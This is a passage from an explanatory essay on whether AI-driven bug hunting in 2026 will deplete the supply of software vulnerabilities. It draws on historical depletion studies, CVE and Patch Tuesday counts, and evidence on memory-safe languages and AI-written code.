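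A third possibility is that the attacks have happened and nobody has noticed yet. GLM-5.3 was released for free only around the end of August. VulnCheck's figures end in June, Lbath and colleagues' figures on listed attacks end with flaws published in mid-July, and Mosk's one-month figures end with flaws published in August. None of them covers enough of the period since the release to show its effect.

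Secret attacks take even longer to appear in the records. A 2012 study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that attackers used zero-days for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. Detection may be faster now, but at that pace an attack that began on 31 August 2026 would become public in July 2027, two months after Amodei's window ends.

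## Will the supply of bugs run out?

The public records for 2026 show no sign so far that the supply of bugs is running out. But the first year of AI search would look much the same whether software contained a small number of flaws or an enormous number.

Amodei's remark that "there's only so many bugs to find" is trivially true of any single program, since a limited amount of code can contain only a limited number of bugs. For his better world to follow, there must also be few enough bugs for defenders to find most of them, developers must remove bugs faster than new code adds them, and the fixes must reach the machines people use.

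### Sparse or plentiful

Security researchers were arguing about how many vulnerabilities software contains long before AI could search for them. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, Schneier (2014) asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. He thought the American government's choice between reporting the flaws it discovers and keeping them for spying should depend on the answer.

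Suppose an attacker secretly knows ten flaws in a program, and a researcher finds and fixes ten without knowing which ones the attacker has. If the program has only 20 flaws, the researcher will on average remove five of the attacker's ten. If it has 10,000, the average is:

10 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.01

In the second case the attacker loses almost nothing, and 9,990 flaws remain for anyone who wants more.

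Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. One of his examples was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Nobody noticed it for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Fixing an easy flaw can therefore hurt an attacker even when the total number of flaws is huge.

Large products probably contain a huge number of security bugs. In 2004, a writer on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker used a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code. At that rate, a product with 30 million lines would have 10,000 serious bugs.

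### Does finding flaws use them up?

In 2004 Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested whether the search for flaws was depleting them. If it was, researchers should find fewer flaws in a given release as it gets older. The usual model of this decline is:

finds per month = (N / θ) × e^(−t/θ)

N is the number of flaws in the release, t is its age in months, and θ sets how slowly the stock runs down.

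Rescorla looked for this pattern in 1,678 vulnerabilities from a public database. He found no significant decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He then pooled all the data, which he knew would exaggerate depletion, and got a θ of 48.6 months. At that rate, it takes 34 months (48.6 × ln 2) to find half the flaws. He also found that serious flaws did not run out any faster than the rest.

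He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case publishing flaws might do more harm than good. In his model, announcing a flaw sets off attacks on people who haven't installed the fix. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if:

p × (secret attacks + public attacks) > public attacks

Here p is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and the other terms are the costs of attacks before and after the announcement. If attacks before the announcement would cost a tenth as much as attacks after it, p has to be above 91 per cent (1 / 1.1). When there are many flaws and few searchers, p is close to zero.

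AI weakens this argument. If thousands of people can run similar models over the same code, someone else is more likely to find the same flaw, so fixing it first becomes more valuable. Rescorla limited his conclusion to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, and thought research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter challenged his finding in *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, whose developers had long prioritized security. They dated flaws more exactly than Rescorla had, by tracing each one through the project's version history. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the code at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6 per cent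 of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

The decline is good evidence of depletion, but Ozment and Schechter could not adjust for how hard people were looking. Some of the drop could have come from researchers moving on to other software. The decline was also slow. Half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface, close to Rescorla's most optimistic estimate. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was probably in the code for most of the study without anyone noticing it.

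New code partly offset the gains. The other 53 vulnerabilities arrived with later versions, so developers added at least 53 flaws while removing 140. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both programs became less vulnerable over time, but that current developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

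### Estimating what remains

Two independent searches of the same program can give an idea of how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, a second team also finds 100, and 50 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all the flaws there are. The total is then:

100 × 100 / 50 = 200

Between them, the teams have found 150 different flaws, so about 50 remain.

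This method greatly underestimates the total if both teams favour the same easy flaws. Suppose the program has 50 easy flaws and 2,000 hard ones, and each team finds all the easy flaws and 50 of the hard ones. On average, the two lists share the 50 easy flaws and just over one hard one, so the formula gives a total of about 195 instead of 2,050. Rescorla suspected that real software was like this, with some flaws obvious enough for several people to find and a large remainder that hardly shrinks.

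Two people using the same AI model are likely to find similar bugs, as with the PHP flaws. Timothée Chauvin, who worked with Epoch AI on its study of Mythos Preview, considers this good for defence in his essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, because the defender will find many of the attacker's bugs. But the extra overlap can make the estimated total number of bugs too low. Chauvin also notes that attackers deliberately search code that automated testing doesn't reach, which reduces the overlap and can make the estimate too high.

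Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested its AI system MDASH on two Windows components in which people had confirmed flaws over the previous five years. MDASH found 96 per cent of those flaws in one component and all of them in the other. These rates may overstate the share of all flaws that MDASH can find, because the test covered only flaws that people had already found, and the model may have learned about some of them in training.

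### The surge of 2026

According to Lbath and colleagues, 89,749 CVE records appeared between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, and was still rising at the end of that period. The share of records rated high or critical also rose, from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026. It still rose when Lbath and colleagues compared only the same issuers and the same types of flaw.

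AI's share of this growth is unknown because most records omit how the flaw was found. Only 2,290 of the records from the first ten months of 2026 credit an AI system, though that is up from 268 in all of 2025.

Where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, monthly reports of serious flaws at least ten years old were also 6 to 11 times as numerous between July and October as in 2025. Much of this increase reflects the general surge in reports, since old bugs' share of the dated records rose by only six to nine percentage points. That makes it weaker evidence of a large remaining supply of bugs than it first appears. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2 to 3 per cent of records, so these figures may not hold for other software.

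Microsoft's monthly fixes show a similar rise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) gives totals of 164 in April, 120 in May, 200 in June, 570 in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. The Next Web's *Microsoft patches a record 974 flaws, and two are already under attack* puts August at about 620, so the apparent dip that month depends on how the fixes are counted. It quotes Dustin Childs, who reviews Microsoft's patches each month, as saying AI-assisted discovery "shows no signs of slowing down".

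### Why rising counts don't settle it

The number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look as well as on how many there are. Imagine two collections of software, one with 1,000 undiscovered flaws and one with 100,000. Before AI, researchers find 50 a year in each. AI then makes the search six times as effective, so that each year researchers find 30 per cent of the flaws remaining in the first collection and 0.3 per cent in the second. If nobody adds new code, the yearly finds are:

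| Year of AI search | Small stock (1,000) | Large stock (100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 210 | 299 |
| 3 | 147 | 298 |
| 6 | 50 | 296 |

The first year is identical. In the small collection, finds don't return to their old level until the sixth year, by which time researchers have found 88 per cent of the flaws.

By October 2026, Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for only about six months, and the search was still intensifying as models improved and more people used them. Among the 2026 records that name a finder, 70 per cent of the credits went to people or organisations with no earlier credit. Publication lags behind discovery, so some of the October records describe flaws found in the summer or earlier.

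A better test would be to search the same code repeatedly with the same effort. The closest example so far is curl. After other AI tools had prompted hundreds of fixes, two scans with Anthropic's tools found only six vulnerabilities, nearly all minor. This suggests that serious flaws in curl are becoming scarce, though the supply hasn't necessarily run out. But few projects have had as much scrutiny.

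Chauvin is more optimistic about code that Mythos Preview has already searched. He guesses that the model and earlier tools have found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe vulnerabilities there, and infers that no later model will find as many old flaws in it. He argues that nobody had searched most of this code for vulnerabilities before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot once somebody reads the right lines. He makes exceptions for some memory errors, mistakes that depend on exact timing, and weaknesses in the design of encryption protocols.

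His argument is plausible, but he acknowledges that the percentage is a guess. Attackers can also exploit a known flaw until it is patched, and maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November.

Other practitioners are divided. Lbath and colleagues cite some who expect the surge to end once people have searched existing code, and others, including curl's Daniel Stenberg, who argue that fixing one bug at a time doesn't lead to an end point. In September, Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, predicted that the numbers would keep rising and then fall as AIs "run out of vulnerabilities to find". He said nobody knew how high they would go or how quickly they would fall. This is more hopeful than his 2014 view but consistent with it, because AI may be able to exhaust a stock of bugs that was too large for human searchers.

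### Old machines keep their flaws

A flaw fixed in the latest version of a program can survive for years on machines that run an older one. Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (May 2026) that the 271 flaws Mozilla had fixed in Firefox would never again be available to attackers. That is close to true for Firefox, which most people can update easily, but much less true for a program inside a thermostat or a factory controller. Schneier had distinguished between systems that owners can patch and those they can't a month earlier, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

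Finding bugs can make such devices less safe, because attackers can learn from each published fix about a flaw that the device will have until somebody replaces it. Chauvin expects AI bug discovery to favour defenders in the long run, but he predicts a rough transition in 2026 and 2027 because updates are slow.

### Safer code from the start

The other route to Amodei's better world is to write software with fewer flaws. The best evidence for this comes from changing programming languages. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers often exploit such errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. On Android, memory errors fell from 76 per cent of platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025, as Google moved new code to such languages. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 protections and considered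 the evidence strong only for this one.

A fall in memory flaws' share of all flaws doesn't show how much their number fell. If Android had 76 memory flaws and 24 others in 2019, and the others stayed at 24, a share of 20 per cent would mean six memory flaws, a drop of 92 per cent. If the others became more common, the drop would be smaller. Memory-safe languages also do little to prevent many other mistakes, such as a faulty check of who may see a file.

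Converting old code is much harder than writing new code safely. Lbath and colleagues report that language models have translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. By comparison, the first OpenBSD version in Ozment and Schechter's study had about 10 million lines.

Developers can also make existing code safer by removing parts that nobody needs. Researchers who cut unused features from the Linux kernel eliminated 50 to 85 per cent of the code open to attack. Another approach is formal verification, in which a mathematical proof shows that a program cannot fail in a specified way. Sistany describes an argument by computer scientist Adam Chlipala that a proof permanently rules out a whole category of bug, whereas a patch removes only one bug. AI has made proofs easier to produce, but the largest result Lbath and colleagues cite, from Anthropic, covers only crashes in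 123 libraries, and only for inputs of limited size.

There is less evidence on the security of code that AI writes. In one benchmark study that Lbath and colleagues cite, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while writing patches. Another study tested whether models make the same mistakes. Engineers sometimes run several versions of a program and compare their results, so that an error in one shows up as a disagreement with the rest. This works only if the versions fail in different places. Three versions written by language models gave 43 per cent of the benefit of fully independent versions, so their errors overlapped considerably.

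The number of new flaws depends on the amount of new code as well as its quality. If AI halves the number of flaws per line but leads people to write three times as many lines, they will add 50 per cent more flaws than before. New security features can add flaws too. In Ozment and Schechter's study, the version of OpenBSD with the most reported flaws per line of new code was one that added encryption software.

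Developers could offset this by having AI search new code before they release it. Chauvin expects that new software will then ship largely free of vulnerabilities. That would be an improvement on 2026, when maintainers have had to repair flaws in programs already in use. But companies would still have to fix what the search finds before they ship, and a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself.
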